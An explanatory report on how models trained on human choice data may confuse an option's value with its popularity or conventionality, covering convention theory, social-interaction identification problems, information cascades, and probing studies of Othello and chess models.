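# Whether models trained on human choices learn the world's rules or human conventions

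## What goes into a human choice

Many machine-learning models learn to predict human choices from records of them, such as the moves chess and Go players made, the products shoppers bought, or the chatbot answers raters preferred. These records usually include the choice but not the reason for it. An option may be common because it works well, because it is popular, or because it works only as long as everyone else picks it too. So a model that predicts the choices well may have learned something about how the world works, something about the habits of one group of people, or, most likely, some of both.

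A Go player may answer a stone in the corner with the standard reply for several reasons. The reply may win more games than the alternatives. The player's teacher may have drilled it, having learned it from another teacher. Opponents may expect it, so that it leads to positions both players know, while an equally sound reply would not. The player may never have seen another reply, or may have misread the board and played the standard one in a position it doesn't suit. The game record shows only where the stone was played, so it looks the same in every case.

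Five terms cover these possibilities. The *value* of an option is how well it serves the chooser's goal, given the rules of the situation and whatever happens next. In a game, for example, a move that looks good can lose twenty moves later. A *fashion* is a pattern in which people choose an option because others do, although its value does not depend on what others choose. A *convention* is a pattern in which an option has value because others choose it too, while another option would have served equally well if everyone had settled on it. *Exposure* is whether an option was in front of the chooser, and how prominently. *Error* is a choice that serves the chooser's goal worse than another available option would have, because of a slip, a miscalculation or ignorance.

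"Convention" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The philosopher Nelson Goodman, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), complained that "conventional" can mean usual rather than novel, or optional rather than natural. A commentator who calls a Go move conventional generally means that it is usual. The definition above uses only the optional sense, and a move can be usual without being optional.

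### Two questions

Two questions separate value, fashion and convention: whether an option's payoff depends on what other people choose, and whether the chance that someone chooses it also depends on their choices. Either can be true without the other.

| | Chance of choosing does not depend on others | Chance of choosing depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff does not depend on others** | Value alone: carrying an umbrella in the rain | Fashion: buying a refrigerator because many other people bought it |
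| **Payoff depends on others** | No common name: a farmer who plants wheat whatever the neighbours plant, though the price depends on everyone's harvest | Convention: who rings back when a telephone call drops |

The umbrella example comes from *Diagnosing Norms*, in which the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri sorts collective behaviour by whether people's choices depend on what others do. People use umbrellas whatever their neighbours do, which makes the practice a custom. They buy very high heels because the fashionable people in their circle wear them, and would stop if they thought heels had gone out of fashion. Bicchieri sets aside the farmer's case in a footnote about competitive markets, where each participant acts independently but the outcome depends on what all of them do. This case matters for learning from choices because the results of a choice can depend on other people even when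 the person choosing ignores them.

Both questions are about what would happen if other people acted differently, so correlations aren't enough to answer them. In winter nearly everyone in Philadelphia wears warm clothes and expects others to, but nobody wears a coat because of that expectation. Bicchieri recalls computer science students at Carnegie Mellon who walked through the snow in shorts and flip-flops. Their colleagues stared but kept wearing coats. To test whether expectations cause a behaviour, an experimenter can tell one group what earlier participants did, tell a control group nothing, and compare the two. A cruder method is to ask people what they would do if most of their circle behaved differently.

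Economists make a similar distinction. In *Informational cascades in financial economics*, Romano names two main sources of rational herding: payoff externalities, where other people's actions change what an action is worth, and informational externalities, where they change only what the chooser believes about it. Vives (2009), in *Information and Learning in Markets*, gives coordination games as the best-known case in which payoffs make people act alike. Most theoretical models contain both externalities at once, according to Romano, and real data may as well.

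### Lewis on convention

Most later work on convention starts from David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). Lewis begins with coordination problems, in which several people must each make a choice, their interests mostly coincide, and more than one combination of choices would suit them. He calls a combination a coordination equilibrium if nobody would have been better off had any one person, themselves included, acted differently. A coordination problem has at least two such equilibria in which each person strictly prefers their own choice to any alternative, given what the others did.

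Lewis's telephone example comes from his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio. For about a decade, the exchange there cut off local calls after three minutes without warning. If both parties rang back, they got a busy signal, and if both waited, neither got a call. Residents came to expect the original caller to ring back while the other party waited. The called party could have rung back instead, or the older of the two, or whoever came first in the alphabet. Lewis thought these rules a bit less convenient, since the original caller already knows the number, but any of them could have become the convention if enough people had started following it.

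In Lewis's first definition, a regularity in a recurring situation is a convention when everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform on condition that the others do. The last condition matters most, because it means that people lose their reason to conform if the others stop. Conformity also leads people to expect more conformity, which gives them a reason to conform again, so a convention can last long after anyone remembers how it began. Lewis's final version explicitly requires that there be a possible alternative to the regularity, allows some exceptions, and requires that all this be common knowledge in the group.

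Because the preference is conditional, a choice in a coordination problem depends on beliefs about other people as well as on payoffs. One of Lewis's examples has two players, call them Row and Column, with two options each. Whatever happens, both get the same payoff: 3 each if both take the first option, 1 each if both take the second, −26 each if Row takes the first and Column the second, and 0 each if Row takes the second and Column the first. Let *p* be Row's confidence that Column will take the first option. For Row, taking the first is worthwhile only if

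3*p* − 26(1 − *p*) > 1 − *p*,

which works out to *p* > 0.9. If Row is only 80% confident, Row should take the second option, even though both would be better off if both took the first. Someone who watched that choice and concluded that Row liked the second outcome better would have it backwards.

Under Lewis's definition, a convention can be better or worse than its alternatives. In Rousseau's stag hunt, hunters eat well if they all work together to catch a stag and badly if they split up to catch rabbits. Lewis counts always splitting up as a convention too, since nobody gains by going after a stag alone. Requiring that another option would have served *equally* well is stricter and limits the word "convention" to the arbitrary part of a pattern. Many real patterns have both an arbitrary part and a part that reflects value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cailin O'Connor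 treats arbitrariness as a matter of degree and expects almost everything to be at least a little conventional.

The stag hunt also shows that the payoff question has to cover every option. Whether small game is the sensible choice depends on what the other hunters do, because the stag is worth 2 or nothing depending on them. Looking at small game alone would miss this, since in the usual payoff table it is worth 1 whatever the others do and so looks like pure value.

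Asking people may not reveal whether they are following a convention. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. They would sincerely deny that their language is conventional, but Burge argued that it is, because with similar effort they could have learned a different one that served them as well.

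### Hard cases

Fashions that confer status don't fit well in the fashion cell. Bicchieri's earlier *The Rules We Live By* (2006) gives a payoff table for the miniskirt. The follower gets 1 from wearing one if the trendsetters do, 2 from matching them in long skirts or trousers (which she already owns), and 0 from a mismatch. The trendsetters get 2 from the miniskirt and 1 from anything else, whatever the follower wears. Because only the follower's payoff depends on what others wear, Bicchieri calls this one-sided coordination and distinguishes it from convention, in which everybody wants everybody to conform. Lewis would also exclude some dress codes. If many people want to dress like the majority but also want a differently dressed minority to sneer at, their uniformity isn't a convention, because they don't want everyone to follow it.

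When interpreting choices, it seems better to separate the reasons behind them. To the extent that a shopper buys a miniskirt to be in style, her choice behaves like a convention, because she benefits from matching what others wear and another garment would have done as well if others wore it instead. To the extent that she copies others without benefiting from the match, her choice is fashion. The warmth and comfort she gets are value. One purchase can combine all three in proportions she couldn't state herself.

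Popularity can also be good evidence of quality. A person who knows little about refrigerators does reasonably well to buy the one that many others bought, though its popularity doesn't affect how well it cools. By the two questions this choice is fashion, even though it is reasonable. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) reviews thirty years of theory on how people update their beliefs by watching others. Watching others can pool scattered information efficiently, but it can also lead to inaccurate decisions. In an information cascade, learning stops altogether because each newcomer finds it rational to follow the earlier choices whatever her own information suggests, so the next person learns nothing from her choice. A long run of identical choices may then depend on what the first few people happened to think.

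Sometimes people have reason to avoid what others choose. Lewis's campers look for firewood, and anyone who takes the same direction as another camper is likely to find the ground already stripped. Payoff and choice both depend on what others do, but popularity lowers the payoff. A convention can still form, as when Lewis has four campers agree to go north, east, south and west, and the arrangement survives after they have forgotten the agreement and one of them has left. They are all doing the same thing if their behavior is described as "each keeps to his own direction", but different things if it is described by compass point. The telephone rule has the same feature, so a dataset that records only "rang back" or "waited" would show an even split with no visible pattern.

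Exposure also affects what people choose. If a shop puts its bestsellers by the door, a customer who neither knows nor cares what is popular will still buy popular things more often. Other people influence what this customer buys, but only by affecting what the shop displays by the door. Their influence counts as fashion in the sense above only if it remains when the display stays the same.

### Two meanings of "the world's rules"

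The "rules" that a model might learn from choices are also of two sorts. In Arosio's *An Interview with Jaakko Hintikka* (2000), the logician distinguishes definitory rules from strategic ones. The definitory rules of chess set how the pieces move and what counts as winning, without recommending any move. Strategic rules concern which moves are good, and a person can know every definitory rule and still have no idea how to play well. For a model, evidence that it has learned what is possible (the legal moves) is weak evidence that it has learned what succeeds (the winning moves), and vice versa.

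This report counts the rules of a game among the world's rules, even when people invented them, as they did in chess, and uses "convention" for patterns in what players do within those rules. The philosopher Andrei Marmor calls the rules of chess constitutive conventions, which define the activity and don't solve a coordination problem of Lewis's kind. For a player, though, the knight's move is fixed, and once the rules are in place they determine which positions are won, whatever anyone thinks.

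### How a model learns from choices

*Imitation learning* covers several ways of training a model to act as people do. The simplest, behaviour cloning, trains the model to reproduce the choices in a dataset, and that is what the term means here. Each of the *N* records pairs a situation *s* with the option *a* that a person chose. The model assigns a probability to every option, and training lowers the cross-entropy loss,

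L = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*a* | *s*),

which is small when the model gave high probability to what people actually did. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies. Suppose that in some position 67% of players choose move A, 24% choose B and 9% choose C. A model that outputs exactly those numbers has a loss of about 0.83 (using natural logarithms). Now suppose A is the best move, and a second model puts 98% on A and 1% on each of the others. Its loss is about 1.53. The second model would play better and scores worse, because the objective pays for matching people, mistakes included. *Self-play*, in which a program plays against itself and learns from who wins, has no such term for human habits.

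The cross-entropy objective needs no theory of why people choose. Researchers who want one often assume a *softmax choice model*, in which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility *u* times a consistency parameter β:

P(*a*) = exp(β*u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*u*(*b*)),

with the sum running over all the options *b*. Give A, B and C utilities of 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1 the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total of 11.11 gives 67%, 24% and 9%, the same frequencies as before. With β = 2 the chooser is more consistent and takes A about 87% of the time, B 12% and C under 2%. With β = 0 each option gets a third.

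So the softmax model assumes that people make errors, and that they make serious errors less often than minor ones. H. Peyton Young's model of how conventions evolve, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, assumes instead that each player makes the best reply with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random. If ε is 0.3 and the random pick is even across the three moves, players choose A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, even though C is a worse mistake than B.

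*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function that someone's behaviour appears to pursue, often by using a model like softmax in reverse to calculate utilities from choice frequencies. Applied to the 67%, 24% and 9% above with β set to 1, it would return utilities one unit apart. The calculation would be the same whether those differences reflected the strength of the moves, their popularity, or the order in which a textbook printed them.

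## Why choice data alone cannot separate value from popularity

Under the softmax model, choice shares of 67%, 24% and 9% imply utilities one unit apart, as long as each person ignores what everyone else chooses. If people also lean towards whatever is popular, the same shares imply different utilities. The simplest way to allow for this is to add a social term to each option's utility:

P(*a*) = exp(β(*u*(*a*) + *J s*(*a*))) / Σ exp(β(*u*(*b*) + *J s*(*b*))),

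where *s*(*a*) is the share of other people who choose *a*, and *J* measures how strongly that share attracts the chooser. With *J* = 0 this is the ordinary softmax model. With a negative *J* people avoid the crowd, as Lewis's campers do when they look for firewood. The term could stand for a real payoff from matching others (a convention) or for plain copying (a fashion), and the formula is the same either way.

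Taking logarithms gives the comparison between two options:

log(P(A)/P(B)) = β(*u*(A) − *u*(B)) + β*J*(*s*(A) − *s*(B)).

Choice records supply the shares, and so everything in this equation except the utility gap and *J* (setting β to 1, as before). Three options give two such equations, for two utility gaps and *J*, which is one unknown too many. Every row of this table reproduces the 67%, 24% and 9% exactly:

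| Social pull *J* | Utility of A minus utility of B | Utility of B minus utility of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.61 |

In the last row B is slightly better than A, although people choose A nearly three times as often.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would be enough to recover it. Charles Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, distinguishes identification from the statistical problem of having too small a sample, and considers identification the more fundamental problem of the social sciences. A million more choices from the same population would estimate the three shares more precisely but leave *J* as uncertain as before. Recovery can fail even without social influence. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows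 that a utility function can be unique in theory and still not be recoverable from finite choice data.

A model can predict choices in the population that produced its training data without separating value from popularity. It can output 67%, 24% and 9% and be right, whichever row is true. Failing to separate the two becomes a problem when someone reads those probabilities as values, or uses the model where different options are popular.

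### Two possible majorities

The economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf studied the case of two options, coded +1 and −1. Let +1 have value *h* and −1 have value −*h*. Let *m* be the average choice, which is 0 if people split evenly and 1 if everyone picks +1. The social term adds *Jm* to the utility of +1 and subtracts it from the utility of −1. Under softmax, the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1 is then tanh(β(*h* + *Jm*)), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. If people are right about what others do, the average they respond to must also be the average they produce:

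*m* = tanh(β(*h* + *Jm*)).

Suppose neither option is better, so *h* = 0, and let β*J* = 1.5. One solution is *m* ≈ 0.86, since 1.5 × 0.86 = 1.29 and tanh(1.29) ≈ 0.86. An average of 0.86 means that 93% of people choose +1. A learner that omits the social term attributes the 93% to value alone and estimates log-odds of about 2.6 in favour of +1, although the true difference in value is zero.

The equation treats the two options alike, so *m* ≈ −0.86 solves it too. To see how a population reaches one or the other, let people respond in each round to the average of the round before. If 55% start out choosing +1, the share climbs to 57%, 61%, 66% and 72%, and passes 92% after nine rounds. If 45% start out choosing +1, the same thing happens in reverse and −1 ends up with the 93%. Both majorities are stable, in that a population knocked a little way off drifts back. An even split also satisfies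 the equation, but any slight imbalance grows. (When β*J* is below 1 the imbalance shrinks instead, and the even split is the only solution.)

The majority can also settle on the worse option. If β*h* = −0.1, a small difference in favour of −1, people choosing on value alone would pick +1 about 45% of the time. With β*J* still at 1.5, one stable outcome has 90% choosing +1 and another has about 95% choosing −1. Someone who infers value from the first population alone gets even the sign of the difference wrong.

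### The reflection problem

In these examples *J* is known, but a researcher with real data has to estimate it, usually from the tendency of people in the same group to behave alike. *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* (Manski, 2000) distinguishes three explanations for this tendency, using school achievement as an example. In an *endogenous interaction*, a student does better because classmates do better. In a *contextual interaction*, the student does better because of the classmates' characteristics, such as coming from richer families. With *correlated effects*, classmates don't influence each other, and their results are similar because they share a teacher or have similar backgrounds.

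Fashion and convention are both endogenous interactions. Value usually appears as a correlated effect, because people in the same circumstances tend to find the same option good. An error that a whole Go club learned from one teacher also appears as a correlated effect.

To see why outcome data don't separate these, take a linear model. Let *y* be a student's score, *z* a measure of the student's own family background, and ȳ and z̄ the averages of these in the class:

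*y* = *a* + *b*ȳ + *cz* + *d*z̄ + noise.

Here *b* is the endogenous interaction and *d* the contextual one. The model assumes for now that shared teachers and the like play no part. The class average ȳ is made up of the scores that the equation is supposed to explain, so it can't vary freely. Averaging both sides over the class gives

ȳ = *a* + *b*ȳ + (*c* + *d*)z̄, and so ȳ = (*a* + (*c* + *d*)z̄)/(1 − *b*),

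provided *b* isn't 1. Putting this back into the first equation gives

*y* = *a*/(1 − *b*) + *cz* + [(*d* + *bc*)/(1 − *b*)]z̄ + noise.

A regression can estimate *c* and the whole bracket, but it can't estimate *b* and *d* separately. Suppose *c* and the bracket both equal 1. Then *b* could be 0.5 with *d* = 0, or 0 with *d* = 1, and every class in the data would look the same.

The two cases differ once someone intervenes, for example with tutoring that directly adds 10 points to the scores of half the class. If *b* = 0, the tutored students gain 10 points and the others gain nothing. If *b* = 0.5, the others improve too, which helps the tutored students further, and eventually the tutored students gain 15 points and the others gain 5.

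Manski named this the reflection problem after a person and their mirror image, which move at almost the same time. Someone who knew nothing about optics could not tell, however long they watched, which one was making the other move.

Ruling out contextual interactions (*d* = 0) does not always identify *b*. Manski (1991) showed in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* that *b* is still not identified if *z* has no effect on *y*, if everyone in a group has the same *z*, or if the average of *z* is the same in every group. The same problem occurs if *z* determines which group a person belongs to. Identifying *b* requires personal attributes that are "moderately" related to group membership, and the data may not contain any.

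Researchers who don't know which groups matter also can't find out by regressing people's behaviour on the average behaviour of their group. The coefficient is always exactly one, because the average is calculated from the same behaviour. This happens with any grouping whose averages differ, so grouping Go players by birth month would seem to show that players copy others born in the same month. Manski thought this problem partly explained why many economists could keep dismissing social effects while sociologists treated them as fundamental, since the available data couldn't show that either side was wrong.

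Establishing that an interaction is endogenous wouldn't show what kind it is. In Manski's example, drug use among young people in poor neighbourhoods might spread because it carries less stigma once it is common, or because people see their friends apparently enjoying it and conclude that it is attractive. Information about the harms of addiction should weaken the second process but not the first.

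### Information cascades

How good popularity is as evidence of value depends on how many of the choices reflect independent judgement.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, model people deciding in turn whether to adopt a behaviour. Adopting costs ½ and has the same value for everyone, either 1 or 0 with equal probability. Each person receives a private signal, high or low, that is correct with probability *p*, and sees what everyone before them chose but not their signals. Nobody's payoff depends on what others choose, so any uniformity that results is fashion.

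Let *p* = 0.7. The first person follows her signal. If she adopts, everyone behind her can infer that her signal was high, and the probability that the behaviour is worthwhile rises from 50% to 70%. The second person adopts if his signal is high. If it is low, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin. He therefore has an 85% chance of adopting if the behaviour is worthwhile and a 65% chance if it is not, so his adoption is weaker evidence than hers. If both adopt, the probability that the behaviour is worthwhile is about 75%.

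Now suppose the third person gets a low signal. Her estimate falls to 57%, which is still above half, so she adopts. She would also have adopted with a high signal, so the people behind her learn nothing from her choice. The fourth person is in the same position, and so is everyone after that. After a thousand adoptions, the probability that the behaviour is worthwhile is still 75%, as it was after the second. A learner that counted the thousand adoptions as independent judgements would be almost certain that the behaviour is worthwhile.

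If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel and the third is in the same position as the first. Even with signals barely better than chance, though, the probability that a cascade has started after ten people is above 99.9%. With *p* = 0.7, about three in four cascades end up on the right choice. Somebody who relied only on a private signal would be right 70% of the time, so the crowd's advantage is about five percentage points. Somebody who could see a hundred of the private signals would almost never be wrong.

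Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently reached a similar conclusion. In his example, a hundred people choose between two restaurants, A and B, and all know that A is slightly more likely to be good. The first diner has a tip favouring A, and the other 99 have equally reliable tips favouring B. The second diner sees someone in A and infers that person's tip. It cancels out his own, so he chooses A because it was slightly more likely to be good to begin with. Each later diner does the same, and all hundred eat at A.

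If the first person to choose is slightly better informed than the rest, the second defers to her, and the cascade rests on a single signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that everyone from the third person on would be better off if the first were slightly less well informed than the others, because the second would then use his own judgement.

Cascades are also fragile because they rest on so little information. A public signal weaker than one person's private signal can break a cascade, however many people have joined. By contrast, sanctions, a taste for conformity and payoffs from matching others hold a pattern in place more firmly as more people follow it. In simulations with *p* = 0.75, the thousandth person was in a correct cascade 81% of the time if no public information arrived, 86% if one piece arrived on average, and 98% if ten did.

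One possible real case of a cascade involves 84 corn growers in a New Mexico village. A new hybrid seed yielded three times as much as the old one, and the share of growers planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the new corn tasted worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues plausibly suggest that a mistaken cascade had corrected itself, but farmers trying the seed and disliking the result would produce the same percentages.

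### An experiment on taste and conformity

To measure taste and social influence separately, an experimenter must know what people would choose alone and control what they see of others' choices. Dvorak and Fischbacher did this with 174 students at the University of Konstanz in *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* (2024). The students chose between pairs of paintings, one of which they later received as a postcard, and between pairs of answers to knowledge questions. In each task, they made 50 choices without information about anyone else, then 10 after seeing what five other students had picked. Those five had chosen without seeing anyone's choices, so the majority shown was never the result of copying.

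Students asked about the same pair twice might have repeated their first answer to be consistent, so the experimenters predicted each student's taste from other comparisons. A student who mildly preferred painting B to C, and C to A, probably preferred B to A. Students used a slider to show how strong each preference was.

The model they fitted is a close relative of the softmax model with a social term. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to

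exp(λ*v*) · *s*^*f*,

where *v* is the measured taste, λ its weight, *s* the share of people the student expects to choose the option, and *f* the strength of social learning. With *f* = 0 a student ignores others, with *f* = 1 the odds follow the expected shares in proportion, and with *f* above 1 majorities have a disproportionate pull, which Dvorak and Fischbacher call conformity.

Students used both taste and social information in both tasks, but in different proportions. *f* was about 2.6 for knowledge questions and about 1.2 for paintings. Expecting a two-to-one majority for an option therefore multiplied a student's odds of choosing it by about six for a question and a little over two for a painting. The weight on the student's own measured preference was larger for paintings (5.1 against 2.9). This pattern makes sense if people treat others' answers partly as evidence, since five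 strangers know more about the right answer to a quiz question than about which postcard somebody else would like.

The strength of social influence also depended on the setting. In some sessions an outside evaluator looked at the choices and picked one participant to receive an extra 10 euros, and in others the evaluator picked one to lose 10 euros. For paintings, students conformed less when they might be rewarded and more when they might be punished. For questions, neither affected how much they conformed. A value of *J* estimated in one setting may therefore be wrong in another, even for the same kind of choice.

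Even with this much control, the answer depended partly on the model's assumptions. The main model allows for students expecting others to share their taste. A simpler version that leaves this out estimated *f* for paintings at 0.58 instead of 1.22, which makes the average student clearly not conformist rather than slightly conformist. The main model predicted better, but both estimates came from the same choices.

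Dvorak and Fischbacher then used the fitted model to simulate a hundred rounds of students watching one another. The majority usually ended up choosing what students had preferred on average, and the researchers conclude that social norms are not arbitrary and that it can be reasonable to infer preferences from average behaviour. This is the best evidence here that popularity reflects underlying preferences, although the simulations assume that tastes stay fixed. For knowledge questions, however, the average preference was only what students believed, and where most of them leaned towards the wrong answer, the simulated groups tended to converge on it. In further simulations where one in five people strongly favoured one option and the rest mildly favoured the other, conformity could lead everyone to choose the minority's option.

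### Variation that restores identification

If popularity and value always change together, no method can separate them. Researchers therefore need to find or create data in which one changes while the other stays constant.

The most direct way to separate value from popularity is to randomise what people see. In the two-option model, the log-odds of choosing +1 are 2β(*h* + *Jm*), where *m* is the average choice people believe others make. Suppose one random group is told that others split evenly (*m* = 0) and another that 80% chose +1 (*m* = 0.6). If the log-odds are 0 and 1.8, then β*h* = 0 and β*J* = 1.5, which separates the two effects. The Music Lab experiment similarly varied the download counts that listeners saw, and recommender systems can shuffle their results to correct for the effect of position on clicks. Randomising exposure shows how strongly people respond to popularity,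 but not why. To find out why, an experimenter can also give people good information about quality. Copying should then fade if people were doing it to judge quality, but not if they copy for its own sake. Manski cautions that groups formed for an experiment may not behave like groups in ordinary life.

Comparing separate populations can help separate value from popularity without an experiment. If two towns have no contact and the same options, the value of each option should be the same in both, while the accidents of history will differ. Suppose that 90% choose +1 in one town and 5% in the other. Each town supplies one equation, and solving the two together gives β*J* ≈ 1.5 and a small value difference in favour of −1, as in the example above. But this method assumes that the towns differ only in their history, and correlated effects violate that assumption. Agreement between towns is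 also harder to interpret than disagreement, because either a strong value difference or a shared teacher would produce it.

Changes over time help separate value from popularity when popularity moves first and choices follow. According to Manski, using the group's past behaviour in place of its current behaviour solves the reflection problem if the researcher already knows how long people take to respond. New evidence about an option also helps, because it may quickly end a cascade, whereas a convention can survive the news that another option would have been slightly better, since nobody gains by switching alone. Records that keep the order of choices are more useful than final tallies because the first two people in the queue provide more information than the next thousand, who may be copying them.

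Researchers can also ask people what they expect and why they made their choices. Manski argues that economists' hostility to such questions has little scientific basis, and that surveys of expectations have produced coherent, useful answers. But people can be sincerely wrong about whether they are following a convention, as in Burge's example of an isolated language community.

Finally, some datasets record what happened after the choice, such as who won the game or how much corn the field produced. Where outcomes are available, they are the most useful addition because they measure value without relying on popularity. But they can still mislead. Strong players may favour a move that wouldn't help weak ones, and nobody observes how the same game would have gone after a different move. The outcome measure may also leave out part of what people wanted. Judged by yield alone, the New Mexico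 growers made a mistake when they gave up the hybrid seed, but they were growing corn to eat, so yield wasn't all that mattered to them.

Outcome data makes fashions easier to detect than conventions. A merely fashionable option does no better than the neglected alternative, but a conventional option does better as long as everyone else follows it. For example, accident records from a country that drives on the right would show that driving on the left is extremely dangerous. Showing that the choice of side was arbitrary would also require records from a country that drives on the left.

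## Whether a model trained on game records learns the rules of the game

Hintikka distinguishes definitory rules, such as how chess pieces move, from strategic rules, which concern how to play well. The definitory rules should be easier to learn from game records, because every recorded move is legal but players disagree about which moves are good. However, whether a move is legal depends on where the pieces stand, and the records list only moves. A network that reliably predicts legal moves must either work out the position or have some substitute that gives the same results.

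In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues proposed chess as a test for language models because a list of chess moves leads to exactly one position, while the state of the world behind an ordinary text is hard to determine.

### Finding a board inside the network

Much of the later work uses Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change many squares, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

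In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next move in games of Othello. The input was a sequence of moves, each represented by a token for one of the 60 playable squares, with no indication of which squares were neighbours. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 tournament games. The top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the network trained on random games and 5.17% of the time for the one trained on tournament games, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain the low error rate, because a network trained without any games that began with one particular opening move still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

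The researchers used *probes* to look for a board inside the network. As a network processes a game, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small separate model that learns to predict from these numbers what is on a given square. A linear probe can only compute one weighted sum of the numbers for each possible answer and pick the answer with the largest sum. Since it can do so little, its success would suggest that the network had already computed most of the answer. Linear probes for black, white and empty squares failed on at least 20% of squares. Slightly more complex probes got only 1.7% wrong on the random-game network, compared with 9.4% on the tournament network and about 25% on an untrained one.

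Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes work if they classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. This raised accuracy from 75% to 99.6%. A high score can mislead if simple features of the input already predict the answer, so Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing every probe with the accuracy those features achieve alone. Here, guessing the most common content of each square at each point in the game is 62% accurate, so the activations add a great deal of information.

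Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues changed the activations in mid-calculation until the probe read a different disc on one square, then let the network finish. The moves in the input still implied the original board, so predictions that fit the edited board would show that the network used its board representation to choose moves. Predictions contained 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it, measured against the legal moves on the edited board. Editing worked as well for boards that no legal game can reach, which rules out memorised positions as the explanation. Nanda and colleagues reduced the errors to 0.10 by simply adding a vector taken from the linear probe.

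These successes came from networks trained on random games, but a network can also learn a usable representation of the board from games that people played to win. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human Othello dataset had been too small, and trained two networks on 16 million human chess games from Lichess. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of its squares, compared with 75% for an untrained network. Karvonen then edited the activations to erase the piece that the network was about to move. After the edit, 92% of its moves were legal on the board without that piece, compared with 41% before.

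### Random games and expert games

Random games are still better for separating rules from habits. Expert records omit both illegal moves and legal moves that experts avoid, and training a network to predict the next move gives it no direct way to tell the two apart. A legal blunder that one expert in a million would play is almost as rare in the data as an illegal move.

In the softmax model, a player who chooses uniformly at random among legal moves has β = 0. Value, fashion and convention then don't affect how often each move appears. If a position has ten legal moves, each appears 10% of the time and illegal moves never appear, so the only thing to learn from the frequencies is which moves are legal. Random play also reaches positions that experts would never allow.

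Li and colleagues edited the contents of each square in the board state represented inside their networks and measured how much this reduced the probability of the predicted move. In the random-game network, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the tournament network, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned strategy along with the rules.

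The gap in legal-move rates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the random dataset was more than a hundred times larger. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on different amounts of both kinds of data. With the full datasets, error rates were below 0.1% for random games and between 3% and 14% for tournament games. With 20,000 games of each, error rates were higher for random games (24% to 42%) than for tournament games (5% to 20%). They tested each model on the kind of game it had trained on, and tournament games are more predictable. If nearly everyone plays one of two replies, a model that repeats those replies will rarely make an illegal move. A high legal-move rate on human games therefore partly reflects how predictable the players are.

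### Legal moves without a coherent board

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of how little a legal-move rate can reveal about what a model has learned. In the example, players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until all are full. The only illegal move is dropping a disc into a full column. A model that always assigns each column a probability of one in seven contains no information about the board, yet its prediction is legal in more than 99% of positions.

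"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two stricter tests. The *compression* test takes two move sequences that reach the same position and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes sequences that reach different positions and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are legal in one but not the other. The paper also tries detours, replacing some of the model's moves with other legal ones and checking whether the model can still finish without an illegal move.

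They applied these tests to Li and colleagues' two Othello networks and to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Some of the taxi models trained on shortest routes and others on random walks through the streets.

| Training data | Legal next step | Compression (1 = perfect) | Distinction, recall (1 = perfect) | Finished legally with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
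| Othello, tournament games | 95% | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 99.99% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Manhattan, shortest routes | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Manhattan, random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The shortest-route model found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys when nobody interfered with its route. Even the random-walk model didn't have a consistent map. When the researchers reconstructed the streets its directions implied, some had impossible orientations or needed flyovers across other streets. Correct directions with random mistakes added at the model's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

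The compression and distinction scores are somewhat unfair to a model of expert play. The tests count a continuation as allowed only if the model gives every step at least a 1% probability. A good imitator of experts should give most legal blunders less than that, so the tests treat those blunders as moves the model classes as illegal. The order of moves may also be evidence of who is playing. Karvonen's network estimated the players' skill, and a good imitator's predictions should vary with skill even when the position is the same.

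The network may play worse when it estimates that the players are low-skilled, which can look like a loss of ability. After 20 random opening moves, the network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess engine Stockfish fell from 70% to 17%. A probe classified 99.4% of such games as played by low-skilled players, and adding a "high skill" vector to the activations raised the win rate to 43%. Much of the drop was probably due to the network imitating bad players.

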